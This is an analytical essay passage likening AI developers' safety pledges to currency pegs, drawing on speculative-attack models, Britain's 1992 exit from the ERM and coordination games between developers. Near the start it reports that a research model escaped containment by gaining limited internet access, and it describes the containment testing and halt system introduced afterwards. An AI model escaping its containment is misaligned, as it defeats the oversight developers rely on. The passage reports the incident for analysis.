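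The second pause was broader. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause was short, but it affected the company's most important projects. Anthropic illustrates normal progress with 9-fold yearly growth, and at that rate eleven days add about 7%. OpenAI could keep selling its existing products, so it probably didn't lose much revenue, but it lost time against its rivals and the use of some very expensive machines.

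It is less clear that a pledge required this pause. The framework tied safeguards to a model's capabilities, not to accidents. If the research model was at the Critical level, it should already have had adequate safeguards during development, and its unplanned connection to the internet suggests that it didn't. The pause would then be a response to a breach of the framework. If the model was below that level, OpenAI did more than it had promised. That would be good evidence that the company is cautious, at least after an accident, but not that it keeps promises it would rather drop.

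An uncommitted firm would very likely have stopped too, at least for a few days, because a model that escapes its containment is a legal and commercial danger to its maker as well as a danger to others. But such a firm might have skipped the work that followed. OpenAI reports that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, that its strongest models continually test the containment, and that each model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff and then to release. These measures slow the company down even when nothing has gone wrong and nobody is watching. If they are still in place in two years, they will be better evidence of commitment than the eleven days were, though for now outsiders know of them only from OpenAI.

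One of the measures also bears on Masson and Drazen's problem. A government that defends its peg through a slump usually finds the next defence harder. OpenAI lost eleven days to its rivals, which tends to make another halt harder to order. But it also came out of the pause with a quicker way to stop, which may make the next halt easier. It says that a central system can now stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

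## Attacks on pegs whose resources are running out

A government that wants to keep its peg may still run out of the dollars it needs to do so. The first economic model of a speculative attack covers this case. It assumes everyone knows the peg will fail, and it predicts that traders will attack while the central bank still has a good part of its reserves.

### From gold to currencies

The model began with Salant and Henderson's *Market Anticipations of Government Policies and the Price of Gold* (1978), which studied a government that holds down the price of gold by selling from its stockpile. Gold pays no interest, so investors want to hold it only if they expect its price to rise. While the price is fixed, they don't buy, and jewellers and manufacturers gradually use up the stockpile. If investors never bought, the price would jump on the day the stockpile ran out. But investors expect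 this jump and want to buy just before it, so they end up buying all the remaining gold at once, well before jewellers and manufacturers would have used it up.

Something like this had already happened to the London Gold Pool, a group of central banks that sold gold from 1961 to keep its price at $35 an ounce. *I Don't Want Your Dollars* (Goldstein and Neumeyer, 2026) describes how the drain on the pool's gold sped up after Britain devalued the pound in November 1967 and ended in a run that closed the pool in March 1968.

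Salant and Henderson worked at the US Federal Reserve, where Paul Krugman was an intern in 1977. Krugman realised that their reasoning also applied to a central bank's foreign currency, as he recalled in Slate (1997). His resulting paper, *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1979), describes a standard crisis in which reserves fall gradually for a while, and then traders suddenly take everything that is left. Robert Flood and Peter Garber published a simpler version in 1984, which economists now usually teach.

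The reserves fall because the government spends more than it raises and has the central bank create money to cover the difference. Krugman (1999) writes in *Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises* that the peg must collapse in this type of model because the government ultimately can't control its need to create money.

### When the attack comes

Take the crown again, pegged at 10 US cents. It is easier here to count the crowns that a dollar costs, so the peg is 10 and a higher number means a weaker crown. Two things stand behind the country's money: the central bank's reserves, and its domestic credit, which is mostly lending to its own government. The model makes four assumptions:

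1. People hold less money when interest rates are higher. The strength of this response is α. If α is 2, a rise of 10 percentage points makes people want about 20% less money.
2. Local prices follow the exchange rate. If a dollar costs 10% more, people need 10% more crowns to buy the same things.
3. The home interest rate exceeds the foreign rate by however fast people expect the crown to lose value.
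4. Credit grows at a steady rate, μ, whatever happens to the reserves.

While the peg holds, the amount of money people want stays the same, so when the central bank creates another crown, somebody swaps a crown for dollars. Flood and Kramer (1996) point out in *Economic Models of Speculative Attacks and the Drachma Crisis* that each increase in credit therefore reduces the bank's reserves by the same amount.

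Traders need to know what a dollar would cost if the peg ended now and the reserves were gone. Economists call this the shadow exchange rate. Let s be the pegged rate and d today's credit, both in logarithms, with units chosen so that the money people hold under the peg is also s. After t years, credit is d + μt. With no reserves left, that is all the money there is. The crown would then lose value at the rate μ, interest rates would be higher by μ, and people would want to hold less money by αμ. The crown would be weaker by that amount too:

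shadow rate = d + μt + αμ

The attack comes when the shadow rate reaches the peg. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives its date, T:

T = (s − d)/μ − α

Suppose s − d is 0.6, credit grows by 10% a year (μ = 0.1), and α is 2. Without an attack, the reserves would last 0.6/0.1 = 6 years. By the formula, the attack comes after 6 − 2 = 4 years.

| Year | Reserves, per 100 crowns of money | Shadow rate, crowns per dollar | Gain from buying dollars at 10 if the peg then ends |
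|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 6.7 | −33% |
| 2 | 33 | 8.2 | −18% |
| 3 | 26 | 9.0 | −10% |
| 4 | 18 | 10.0 | 0% |
| 5 | 10 | 11.1 | +11% |
| 6 | 0 | 12.2 | +22% |

Suppose traders expected the peg to last until the reserves reached zero in year six. The dollar would then jump from 10 crowns to 12.2 overnight, and anyone who had bought dollars the day before would gain 22%. Everyone would try to buy that day, which would exhaust the reserves a day early, so a careful trader would buy the day before that. Repeating this reasoning moves the attack back to year four, when the dollar would no longer jump. The attack would not come earlier, because traders who broke the peg in year three would have paid 10 crowns for dollars that were suddenly worth 9.

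In year four, people swap 18 of every 100 crowns for the last of the reserves. The exchange rate doesn't move that day, but the crown starts losing 10% of its value a year. Interest rates rise to match, and at those rates people want to hold only the remaining 82 crowns. *The Operation and Collapse of Fixed Exchange Rate Regimes* (Garber and Svensson, 1994) lists the absence of foreseeable price jumps among the principles economists use to build these models.

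Larger reserves delay the attack but don't prevent it. Raising s − d from 0.6 to 0.8 moves it from year four to year six. If s − d stays at 0.6 and credit growth μ doubles to 0.2, the attack comes after one year instead of four, even though the reserves alone would last three. The government causes the collapse by creating money faster than the peg allows, and the traders bring it forward by α years, here two.

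Real traders don't know how fast credit will grow. *Speculative Attacks and Models of Balance of Payments Crises* (1991) reviews versions of the model that add uncertainty, along with foreign borrowing and limits on moving money abroad. With uncertainty, nobody can predict the date of the attack, but traders can estimate the chance that the shadow rate will pass the peg in the next few months. Economists can compare that estimate with what happened.

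### A test on the Mexican peso

Blanco and Garber (1986), in *Recurrent Devaluation and Speculative Attacks on the Mexican Peso*, made this comparison for Mexico, using quarterly data from late 1973 to the autumn of 1982. The government devalued in 1976 and again in 1982. Their method had four steps:

1. Estimate how much money Mexicans wanted to hold at different incomes and interest rates.
2. Combine this with figures for domestic credit and an estimate of the lowest reserves the central bank would tolerate, to get the shadow rate for each quarter.
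3. Estimate how the shadow rate usually moved from one quarter to the next, and how large the surprises were.
4. Calculate the chance that it would be above the peg in the following quarter.

The model predicted well whether the peg would break and what exchange rate would replace it. Goldberg (1990), in *Predicting Exchange Rate Crises*, quotes the conclusion that devaluations came when the rate implied by the model exceeded the peg, and that the predicted new rates were close to the actual ones in the major episodes.

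The model did less well on timing. Blanco (1986) admits in *The Term Structure of the Futures Exchange Rates* that the estimated probabilities peaked during the devaluations rather than before them, which makes them a poor warning. When Blanco changed an assumption about how prices follow the exchange rate, the peaks came earlier. In both the second quarter of 1976 and the first quarter of 1982, the new version gave a high chance of devaluation within nine months. But Blanco made this change after seeing where the first version had failed, and tested it on much the same period, so the result is weaker evidence than a real forecast would be.

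Goldberg's own version used monthly data and allowed for more kinds of shock. It showed a high chance of collapse in November 1981, three months before the peso lost its support and the dollar's price rose by 68%. It also gave false alarms. In one set of estimates, the chance of collapse was 100% in every month of 1983, though the next sudden devaluation in Goldberg's account came in July 1985.

*An Empirical Devaluation Model of the Mexican Peso* (Eng, 2003), an undergraduate thesis, applied Blanco and Garber's method to later years. It estimated the chance of devaluation at only 17% just before the crisis of late 1994, when the dollar rose from 3.4 pesos to more than 5.3. The estimate had been falling for years as Mexico's finances improved. Some economists blame the crisis more on politics, including the murder of the ruling party's presidential candidate, than on the conditions the model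 measures.

The Mexican studies therefore support the idea that a government can't keep a peg while it creates too much money, but they give less support to predictions of exactly when the peg will collapse. One reason is that outsiders must guess how low the central bank will let its reserves go. Goldberg notes that central bankers may know this minimum, but the public can't learn it until the peg collapses. Changing the guess changed the estimated probabilities considerably.

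### What an AI developer can run out of

In this model, reserves are a stock that the promiser uses up by keeping the promise. A developer's closest equivalent is its lead over its rivals. If it delays an AI model for two months to build safeguards while its rivals carry on, its lead shrinks by two months, and it has no quick way to regain that time.

Cash is less like a dwindling reserve, because a developer that investors believe in can raise more, much as a central bank can borrow dollars. Computing power is closer to an income than a stock, because a developer can't save this month's unused machine time for next month. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra adds to the computing bill for as long as it runs.

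Keeping a pledge may even increase staff goodwill, at least among people who joined because of the pledge, so their goodwill counts as part of the exit cost. Other employees may get tired of delays and leave for a rival. Their patience is a resource that the developer uses up by keeping the pledge.

An example with invented numbers shows how a lead can run out. A developer is 12 months ahead of its rivals. Its pledge requires a one-month delay for the first generation of models, two months for the second and so on, because stronger models need stronger safeguards. Its rivals don't delay, and copying its work gains them another month each generation. The developer is willing to lose its whole lead to keep the pledge, but not to fall behind.

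| Generation | Lead at the start | Delay required | Lead left for the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 1 month | 10 months |
| 2 | 10 months | 2 months | 7 months |
| 3 | 7 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 4 | 3 months | 4 months | The developer can't afford the delay |

The pledge becomes unsustainable in the fourth generation. After the second, the developer has kept its word twice and is still seven months ahead, so an observer who looked only at its record and lead would probably feel reassured.

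In this example, whether rivals also delay matters more than the size of the developer's initial lead. Doubling that lead to 24 months only postpones the pledge's failure to the sixth generation. With the original 12 months and a delay that stays at one month, the pledge survives six generations and fails in the seventh. If the rivals accept the same delays, the developer loses only the month per generation that they gain by copying, and it starts the fourth generation nine months ahead.

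The developer might also stop keeping its pledge well before its lead reaches zero. If it insists on staying at least five months ahead, the pledge fails in the third generation. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a "significant lead" implies such a minimum but doesn't specify it in months.

Governments also often give up a peg before they run out of resources. Goldstein and Neumeyer describe how West Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had to buy dollars in 1971 to stop the mark from rising. It could create as many marks as it needed to pay for them, but on May 5, after buying a billion dollars in the first 40 minutes of trading, it gave up the peg because it was unwilling to hold any more. *The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates* (1995) argues that rich countries easily have the resources to beat almost any attack, but that markets doubt whether they will use them. The same doubt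 applies to a wealthy AI developer, which may lose patience with its safety pledge as rivals progress, long before it runs short of money.

### The security standard Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic's pledge to protect its model weights is an example of a promise that came to cost more than the company was willing to pay. RAND, an American research organisation, ranks the security of model weights on five levels. Level 4, the second highest, would protect them from theft by state-level attackers, according to GovAI. Anthropic's old policy committed the company to this standard for more dangerous future models. In the February 2026 rewrite, the company moved it to its recommendations for the whole industry.

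Under the current policy, once AI can automate research, a developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. Anthropic says this would probably mean security roughly in line with Level 4. It also recommends protection against the developer's own people, including the chief executive. That would probably require dividing up access and monitoring employees closely enough that no one could get around the rules on using the models.

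Anthropic's policy includes no cost estimate for any of this. Access controls must slow down the researchers who work with the models every day, so the developer would also use up some of its lead by adopting them. GovAI reports that Karnofsky stressed how much effort the company's existing, weaker protections had taken, and said that Level 5 isn't currently possible. In GovAI's reading, Anthropic had concluded that meeting some of its old commitments on its own would be prohibitively expensive.

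Besides the collective action problem, Anthropic's text on security gives a more specific reason for not promising Level 4 alone. Developers inside a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights, so each would need protection only against the strongest plausible attackers outside it. A developer acting alone has to defend against other developers too, so it must spend more to be equally safe.

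A developer may also get less for the money it spends on security. If three companies have similar models and one protects its weights perfectly, a thief can steal from the other two. This argument is good for a developer in the middle of the pack but much weaker for one that is clearly ahead, since nobody else has an equally capable model to steal.

A developer can still promise effort. Anthropic still commits to completing what it calls "moonshot R&D for security", research into unusual ways of stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, and to maintaining its existing protections. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could also have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of investment for its safety goals. That seems right, because people could check whether Anthropic had kept such a promise even if Level 4 turned out to be too hard. Similarly, a central bank that can't guarantee its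 peg for ever can still say how many dollars it will spend defending it.

GovAI also notes that the old policy never clearly defined its higher standards. So when Anthropic made the promise it later gave up, it probably couldn't have known what keeping it would require. A government that pegs its currency at least knows what it has committed to, even if it misjudges how much defending the peg will cost.

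### Failure without a run

The arithmetic is the part of the model that applies to AI pledges. If a promise takes more resources to keep each year while the promiser has fewer available, it will eventually fail, however sincere the promiser is. Outsiders should therefore compare the resources a pledge will probably require when it falls due with what the developer will have left by then. A developer's ability to keep the pledge today is weak evidence that it will be able to keep it later.

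The government in Krugman's model never cuts its deficit, but if it did, the peg could survive. A developer can similarly make its pledge easier to keep by finding less burdensome safeguards, which is one purpose of the security research Anthropic has promised, or by persuading rivals to accept the same delays. So a pledge that is becoming harder to keep isn't necessarily doomed.

The early, sudden collapse doesn't carry over to safety pledges. A peg breaks in year four because people who hold crowns foresee a loss and avoid it by selling to the central bank, and their selling drains the reserves. A safety pledge isn't an asset that anyone holds, and nobody can buy up a developer's lead. In the example, a researcher who works out in the second generation that the pledge will fail in the fourth can warn people, but the correct prediction doesn't make the pledge fail sooner. The formula's "−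 α", the two years by which traders shorten the peg's life, has no counterpart for pledges.

A pledge can still end early if the developer itself looks ahead. In the third generation of the example, the developer would give up three months of its lead to keep a pledge it expects to drop in the fourth. It might decide that one more generation of trust isn't worth that much. The Swiss central bank may have reasoned this way when it gave up its floor while it could still create all the francs it needed. Anthropic also withdrew its Level 4 commitment in advance, without lowering any existing protection.

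But such a decision depends on what managers privately expect and how much they value being trusted, so outsiders can't work out its date the way traders in the model can. It can also happen gradually. A developer with little lead left over its competitors can accept a slightly weaker safeguard in each generation and call it adequate, whereas a central bank that runs out of dollars can't keep selling them at the old price.

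In the model, traders end a doomed peg while the central bank still has 18 crowns' worth of reserves for every 100 crowns of money. Nobody forces a doomed safety pledge to end early, so people may keep relying on it until it fails, with a generation of models more dangerous than any it covered before.

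## Attacks that succeed because they are expected

In Krugman's model, traders only hasten the end of a peg that was going to fail anyway. But traders can also break a peg that the government could otherwise have kept forever, as *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* (Obstfeld, 1986) showed. Economists call this a self-fulfilling attack. *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (Obstfeld, 1995) reduced the idea to a game with two traders.

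### Two traders and a central bank

Each trader holds 6 units of the local currency, which the central bank will swap for foreign currency until its reserves run out. Selling costs a trader 1 unit, whether or not the reserves run out. If they do, the government devalues and the price of foreign currency rises by half. A trader who swapped 6 units in time then has foreign currency worth 9 units of local currency, a gain of 3, or 2 after the cost of selling.

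| | Reserves of 20 | Reserves of 10 | Reserves of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trader sells | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one sells | Seller −1, other 0 | Seller −1, other 0 | Seller 2, other 0 |
| Both sell | −1 each | 1.5 each | 0.5 each |

With reserves of 20, the peg is safe. The traders have only 12 units between them, so they can't exhaust the reserves, and anyone who sells loses 1.

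With reserves of 6, an attack is certain because selling pays more than holding, whatever the other trader does. Either trader can break the peg alone and make 2. If both sell, each gets 3 units of foreign currency and gains 1.5, or 0.5 after costs.

If the central bank has reserves of 10 and only one trader sells, that trader takes 6, the bank still has 4, and the peg survives. If both sell, they take 5 each and the peg collapses, so each gains 2.5, or 1.5 after costs. Each trader therefore wants to sell if the other will, and to hold if the other won't. The game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither trader would do better by changing course alone. Either both hold and the peg survives, or both sell and it collapses.

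A trader in this middle case should attack if the other has more than a 40% chance of attacking, since at 40% the expected gain (0.4 × 1.5) equals the expected loss (0.6 × 1). Reserves, costs and the size of the devaluation determine the 40%, but nothing in the game determines what the traders believe about each other. A rumour alone could move them from one outcome to the other.

Chamley (2012) calls a fixed exchange rate an open invitation to a stag hunt. In that game, hunters can catch a stag if they all work together, but a hunter who tries alone gets nothing.

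### How doubt makes a peg more expensive to keep

Traders can break a peg without exhausting the central bank's reserves. If they expect a devaluation, they demand higher interest rates, and the government has to allow those rates if it wants to keep the peg. Higher rates deepen a recession, which gives the government more reason to devalue, so the expectation can bring about the devaluation.

*Currency Crisis Models* (Danielsson, 2013) gives a simple version of this spiral. Suppose a government wants its currency to be weaker by some percentage, and its loss from keeping the peg is the square of that percentage. If traders expect the devaluation, interest rates rise by the same percentage. The government suffers from both, so its loss from keeping the peg becomes the square of twice the percentage. Its loss from abandoning the peg is 20.

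| How much weaker the government would like its currency | Loss from keeping a trusted peg | Loss from keeping a doubted peg | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 16 | The peg survives |
| 4% | 16 | 64 | The peg survives only if traders trust it |
| 5% | 25 | 100 | The peg fails |

In the middle row, the government means it when it says it will keep the peg, because it would rather lose 16 than 20. But the traders know it would also rather lose 20 than 64.

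As Drazen's overnight example showed, investors demand higher interest rates when they expect a devaluation sooner. By the Macmillan textbook's figures, investors who fear a 10% devaluation need an extra 10% a year in interest if they expect it in a year, but more than 200% a year if they expect it within a month. A government that could maintain its peg through years of vague doubt may therefore be forced to abandon it within weeks once investors expect a devaluation soon.

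*The Economics of Currency Crises and Contagion* (2000) applies similar reasoning to the Asian crisis. Weak policies left countries open to a sudden loss of confidence, which then forced governments into the response that investors had feared. Weak policies alone can't explain why the crisis was so severe.

### When an escape clause invites the emergency

A government with an escape clause can leave its peg in a slump, which may be better than a rigid promise. But people know it can leave, and their fear that it might leave may force it to, even in an ordinary year.

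Obstfeld's model of these attacks adds a fixed cost of leaving the peg to Barro and Gordon's model, as Angeletos (2013) explains in *Crises and Multiple Equilibria*. Michalski (2018) writes in *Currency crises* that people first sign contracts based on the devaluation they expect, then a shock hits the economy, and then the government decides whether to pay the fixed cost and devalue.

The earlier examples in this vein assumed that each extra job was worth the same to the government, so it gained 5 by devaluing whatever people expected. In Obstfeld's model, a shortfall in output hurts four times as much when it is twice as large. With d for the devaluation and e for the one people expected, as before:

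loss = (shortfall + e − d)² + d², plus C if the government devalues

The government's best devaluation is half of (shortfall + e), which halves the loss before C. Its gain from leaving the peg is therefore (shortfall + e)² ÷ 2, which grows quickly with what people expect. Suppose the shortfall is 4 in an ordinary year and 9 in a slump, a slump comes one year in five, and C is 20.

| | People expect a devaluation only in slumps | People expect a devaluation every year |
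|---|---|---|
| Average devaluation they allow for in contracts | 1% | 5% |
| Gain from leaving in an ordinary year | 12.5 | 40.5 |
| Gain from leaving in a slump | 50 | 98 |
| What the government does | Leaves only in slumps | Leaves every year |
| Its average yearly loss | 34 | 72 |

In both columns, the devaluation people expect matches the average that occurs. In the left column, the government devalues by 5% one year in five, which averages 1%. In the right column, it devalues by 4.5% in ordinary years and 7% in slumps, which averages 5%. The economy and the clause are the same in both, but wages in the right column already allow for a large devaluation, so an ordinary year there hurts almost as much as a slump does in the left column. In Michalski's version, where shocks can be any size within a range, the model can have three equilibria.

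The problem arises because the government can leave the peg whenever it is willing to accept C. An escape clause tied to the world copper price is safer because frightened wage-setters can't change it.

Another remedy is to raise C. If C were 45, the government would never leave in an ordinary year, even if everyone expected it to. During the Asian crisis, the economist Merton Miller proposed that Hong Kong's authorities raise it by selling insurance against a devaluation of their own currency. They would then have to pay out if they devalued. Cover for HK$50 billion, about 6% of the foreign reserves, was supposed to be enough.

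Chiu (2002), in *Signaling versus Commitment Strengthening*, agrees that the insurance would make a peg harder to attack. Miller also thought that selling it would show that the government was determined, but Chiu finds that it generally wouldn't, because a less determined government also gains from being harder to attack and would sell the insurance too. Giving the insurance away might distinguish the two, because only a government that was fairly sure of never paying out would do so. A measure can therefore make a promise more likely to survive while giving outsiders little evidence about whoever made it.

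### One threshold in place of two outcomes

A model with two equilibria can't predict when an attack will come. It therefore can't explain why traders broke Europe's linked exchange rates when they did, since by most accounts they could have done so at any time in the previous two years. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) argued that the two equilibria appear only because economists assumed that all traders see exactly the same conditions and know that they do.

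In a simplified version of their model, a peg of strength θ falls if the share of traders who attack is greater than θ. Attacking costs t and pays 1 if the peg falls. A peg with a strength below 0 falls without an attack, and one with a strength of 1 or more survives even if every trader attacks. If traders know θ exactly, a peg with a strength in between can either survive or fall.

Now suppose each trader sees θ with a small error, and attacks if the reading is below some cut-off. A trader whose reading is exactly at the cut-off has no idea whether other traders' readings are mostly higher or mostly lower. As far as this trader knows, the share who will attack could equally well be 10%, 50% or 90%. The chance that it is greater than θ is therefore 1 − θ. (If the errors are small, θ is nearly the same in all these cases.) At the cut-off, attacking and waiting must be equally good, so the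 expected prize equals the cost:

1 − θ = t, which gives a threshold of θ = 1 − t

If an attack costs 0.3, pegs weaker than 0.7 fall and stronger ones survive. No other cut-off is stable. If traders attacked only on readings below 0.5, for example, a trader with a reading of 0.5 would see a 50% chance of winning 1 for a cost of 0.3. That is a good bet, so traders with slightly higher readings would attack too, and the cut-off would rise until it reached 0.7.

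A peg with a strength of 0.6 still falls because traders expect it to, and it would survive if they left it alone. But its strength and the cost of attacking now determine what they expect, so the model can predict which pegs will fall. It also predicts that if a tax on currency trades raised the cost of attacking, t, to 0.4, pegs with strengths between 0.6 and 0.7 would survive.

Small errors in traders' information matter because they leave each trader unsure what the others know. Suppose each trader's reading of a peg's strength can be wrong by up to 1 point, and the peg can survive if its true strength is above 50 and no one attacks it. A trader who reads 52 knows that the peg is strong enough, but another trader might have read 50 and be unsure. A trader needs a reading above 53 to know that everyone knows, and above 55 to know that everyone knows that everyone knows. Each further level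 requires a reading 2 points higher, so however strong the peg is, there is some level that traders' readings are too low to reach. Morris and Shin conclude that a "grain of doubt" about what others believe can start a crisis, even if every trader privately thinks the peg is sound.

### What public announcements do

Morris and Shin recommend that a government fight such a crisis with a prominent public announcement, because everyone who hears it knows that everyone else has heard it. They think the Clinton administration's $40 billion rescue package for Mexico worked more because it was so public than because of its size.

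But saying more isn't always better. *Currency Attacks and Government Communication* (Galvão and Shalders, 2017) gives an example of a country that is equally likely to be weak, middling or strong. Attacking costs 0.4, and breaking the peg pays 1 if the country is weak, 0.5 if it is middling and nothing if it is strong. Traders have private reports that are right half the time.

| What the government announces | Weak | Middling | Strong |
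|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Peg falls | Peg falls | Peg survives an attack |
| The exact condition | Peg falls | Either outcome | Peg survives |
| Only whether the country is weak | Peg falls | Peg survives | Peg survives |

The vague policy in the last row works best. When traders hear that the country isn't weak, even those with "middling" reports put only a two-thirds chance on the country being middling. An attack would then pay at most two-thirds of 0.5, or 0.33, which is less than the 0.4 it costs.

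This works only if the government has bound itself in advance to admit weakness. If it could decide afterwards what to disclose, it would want to announce good news in full, and traders would take anything less as a reason to attack. A developer's promise to announce when a model crosses a capability threshold has the same problem, because the developer's silence is reassuring only if people believe it would have spoken up.

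Announcements also complicate Morris and Shin's result, because its single threshold depends on traders relying mostly on private information. Real currency markets are full of public information, such as central bank statements, interest rates and the exchange rate itself. If traders share enough of it, they can coordinate again, and both outcomes become possible again. Raising interest rates to defend the peg can have this effect, because it reveals something about the government to all traders at once.

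Sceptics on the other side doubt that there were ever two outcomes. Danielsson notes that nobody has a convincing theory of why markets jump from one to the other, and that most attacks come after conditions have already worsened. A threshold fits that pattern better than pure chance. For a real peg, though, the safest conclusion is that weak pegs are in more danger than strong ones, and that there is a range in which news everyone hears at once can matter more than its content justifies.

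### Britain in September 1992

Britain had joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1990 and promised to keep the pound within 6% of a central rate against the other currencies, the most important of which was the German mark. Germany had just reunified, and its government was spending heavily in the east. Its budget went from roughly balanced in 1989 to a deficit of about 3% of GDP two years later. The Bundesbank raised interest rates to keep inflation down, and the other members had to follow. Britain was in a recession, with unemployment of about 10%, and needed lower rates.

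On the morning of September 16, 1992, the Bank of England raised its interest rate from 10% to 12%. It then announced a further rise to 15%, which never took effect because Britain left the European Exchange Rate Mechanism that evening. Neither rate came near the 200% or more that investors would have wanted for holding pounds if they expected the currency to fall 10% within a month.

The Bank sold most of its reserves that day. The cost is usually given as £4 billion, but that was an early estimate. The Treasury later put the loss at £3.3 billion, as does Danielsson. The Bank must have sold several times that much foreign currency, but it received pounds for its marks, so it lost only as much as those pounds then fell in value.

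Britain still had the means to defend the pound when it abandoned its peg. Ickes (2006), in *Lecture Note on Crises*, reports that its foreign reserves were worth 116% of the monetary base, which is the currency in circulation plus what banks hold at the central bank. In principle, the Bank of England could have bought back every pound of it, but that would have shrunk the money supply to nothing during a recession. Investors knew the government would never do this, even though it was the only way to keep its promise.

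Economists still disagree about whether the attack was self-fulfilling. Those who think it was point out that traders could have forced Britain out well before September 1992 but didn't, and that Britain wasn't printing money to cover its deficits, which is what brings down the peg in Krugman's model. Traders also had an obvious way to coordinate, because George Soros's fund was borrowing and selling pounds by the billion. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2001) shows that one large trader makes all the others more aggressive.

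Supporters of this view sometimes add that interest rates gave little warning before many of these crises. Ickes doubts that this helps their case, because if investors had known a self-fulfilling attack was possible, they should have demanded compensation for that risk too. The lack of warning therefore counts against both explanations.

The argument against calling the attack on Britain self-fulfilling is that Britain had good reasons to leave its peg whatever traders thought. Danielsson points out that the countries with the weakest fundamentals were attacked first and left first, which wouldn't happen if traders chose targets without regard to fundamentals. According to Ickes, the British finance minister was heard singing in the bath after the devaluation, and a government relieved to lose its peg probably didn't see much harm in leaving it.

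The most plausible position seems to be a middle one, in which fundamentals determine whether a crisis will come and beliefs determine when. Burnside, Eichenbaum and Rebelo (2000) argue for this in *On the Fundamentals of Self-Fulfilling Speculative Attacks*, which presents a theory of crises that hit banks and currencies together. German interest rates and the recession put Britain in the range where an attack could succeed, and beliefs determined when it happened. If German rates had come down in the spring of 1992, the pound's peg might have survived, and economists would now cite it as an example of a credible peg.

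### When developers wait for one another

AI developers also face a stag hunt, but in theirs, cooperation keeps the promise instead of breaking it. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to pause and build better safeguards. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

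If both pause, they have time to make their models safer and neither falls behind. If A pauses alone, it falls behind and gains little safety, because B's model is coming anyway. B takes the lead but would have preferred the safer outcome, in which both paused.

The game has two equilibria, one in which both developers pause and one in which both race. If A expects B to pause, it does better by pausing (4 instead of 3), and if it expects B to race, it does better by racing (2 instead of 0). The same is true for B. Both prefer that both pause, but each will pause only if it thinks there is at least a 67% chance that the other will. At 67%, pausing and racing have the same expected payoff, 2.67. In this game, the credibility of one developer's pledge therefore helps determine whether the other pauses too.

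With more developers, doubt about just one of them can lead them all to race. Suppose there are five, and a pause is worth 4 only if all of them join in. If each is 95% confident that any given rival will pause, it sees an 81% chance that all four will, so it pauses too. Now suppose one developer rewrites its safety policy, and the others' confidence in it drops to 70%. Those four now see only a 60% chance that all their rivals will pause, so they race, although they trust one another as much as before. The developer they doubt expects this, so it races too, even if it had intended to pause. Keister (2006), in *Expectations and Contagion in Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, describes a related process in which self-fulfilling expectations can spread a crisis from one country to another.

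Under Morris and Shin's reasoning, two developers may both race although both would rather have paused. If their views of how dangerous the next models are differ slightly, an undecided developer can't tell whether its rival is slightly more worried or slightly less. It puts a 50% chance on the rival pausing, which is below the 67% it needs to pause itself, so it races.

Developers could avoid this by reducing what each one loses if it pauses alone. If the payoff for pausing alone were 1.5 instead of 0, a developer would need to be only 33% confident that its rival would pause too. A series of short pauses might achieve this, with each developer checking that the others have stopped before it extends its own pause.

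The wording of a pledge can also determine which equilibrium developers end up in. If two developers both had a clause like the one in Anthropic's old policy, they would start out bound and stay bound until one of them broke its pledge. Under a clause like the current one, which binds only when there is good evidence about rivals, each could keep racing while it waited for the other to show restraint first.

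### How to tell whether a joint pause could work

All this assumes that developers are in the middle zone, like the traders when reserves are 10, which may not be true. If a head start were worth 5 instead of 3, each developer would race no matter what it expected the other to do, even though both would still be better off if both paused. Trust can't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that was certain its rival would pause would still race. Anthropic's argument that developers face a collective action problem fits either game.

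Developers have reason to support a joint slowdown in either game, because in both they prefer everyone pausing to everyone racing. Their support therefore doesn't show which of the two games they are playing. Either game would also explain why Anthropic is willing to wait 60 to 90 days under a law that binds its rivals, compared with 14 days alone.

A better test is what developers do when a rival has clearly stopped and nothing forces them to follow. In the middle zone they should slow down too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they should speed up, for example by bringing a release forward or moving more computing power to training. OpenAI's eleven-day halt in the autumn of 2026 was too short to be a good test. Anthropic delayed its next training run two months later, but it did so to improve its security and alignment, so the delay is weak evidence that it was responding to OpenAI.

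The terms developers ask for would also be evidence of whether they are in the middle zone or a prisoner's dilemma. In the middle zone, a developer wants to pause, but only once it has proof that the others have stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, developers need penalties as well as proof to hold them to the deal. So if developers kept to a pause they could all verify but nobody could enforce, that would be strong evidence that they were in the middle zone. If they refused any agreement without heavy fines, that would suggest they expected one another to cheat, or expected to be tempted themselves.

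Internal plans would be even more revealing. A company that works out what it would do if a competitor paused for six months has in effect written down its row of the payoff table. Outsiders rarely see such plans, but a court or regulator might.

The answer may differ between companies and change over time. A developer far behind the leaders may gain so much by racing while they pause that it would race even if it expected them to pause, and in the five-developer example one such company is enough to make the others race. As AI speeds up research, a few months' head start may become worth more, which would push even the careful developers towards the prisoner's dilemma. A frightening accident could have the opposite effect if it convinced them that winning was worth less than they had thought.

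## Who can test an AI safety pledge, and what they gain

A trader who doubts a peg can bet against it at once. Suppose crown deposits pay 3 percentage points a year more than dollar deposits, as in the earlier example. A trader who borrows 10 million crowns for a month and holds the money in dollars loses about $2,500 on the difference in interest. If the government devalues by 15% that month, the trader makes about $150,000. The bet is worthwhile if the chance of a devaluation is above 1.7%, so even a slight suspicion gives traders a reason to study the government's finances.

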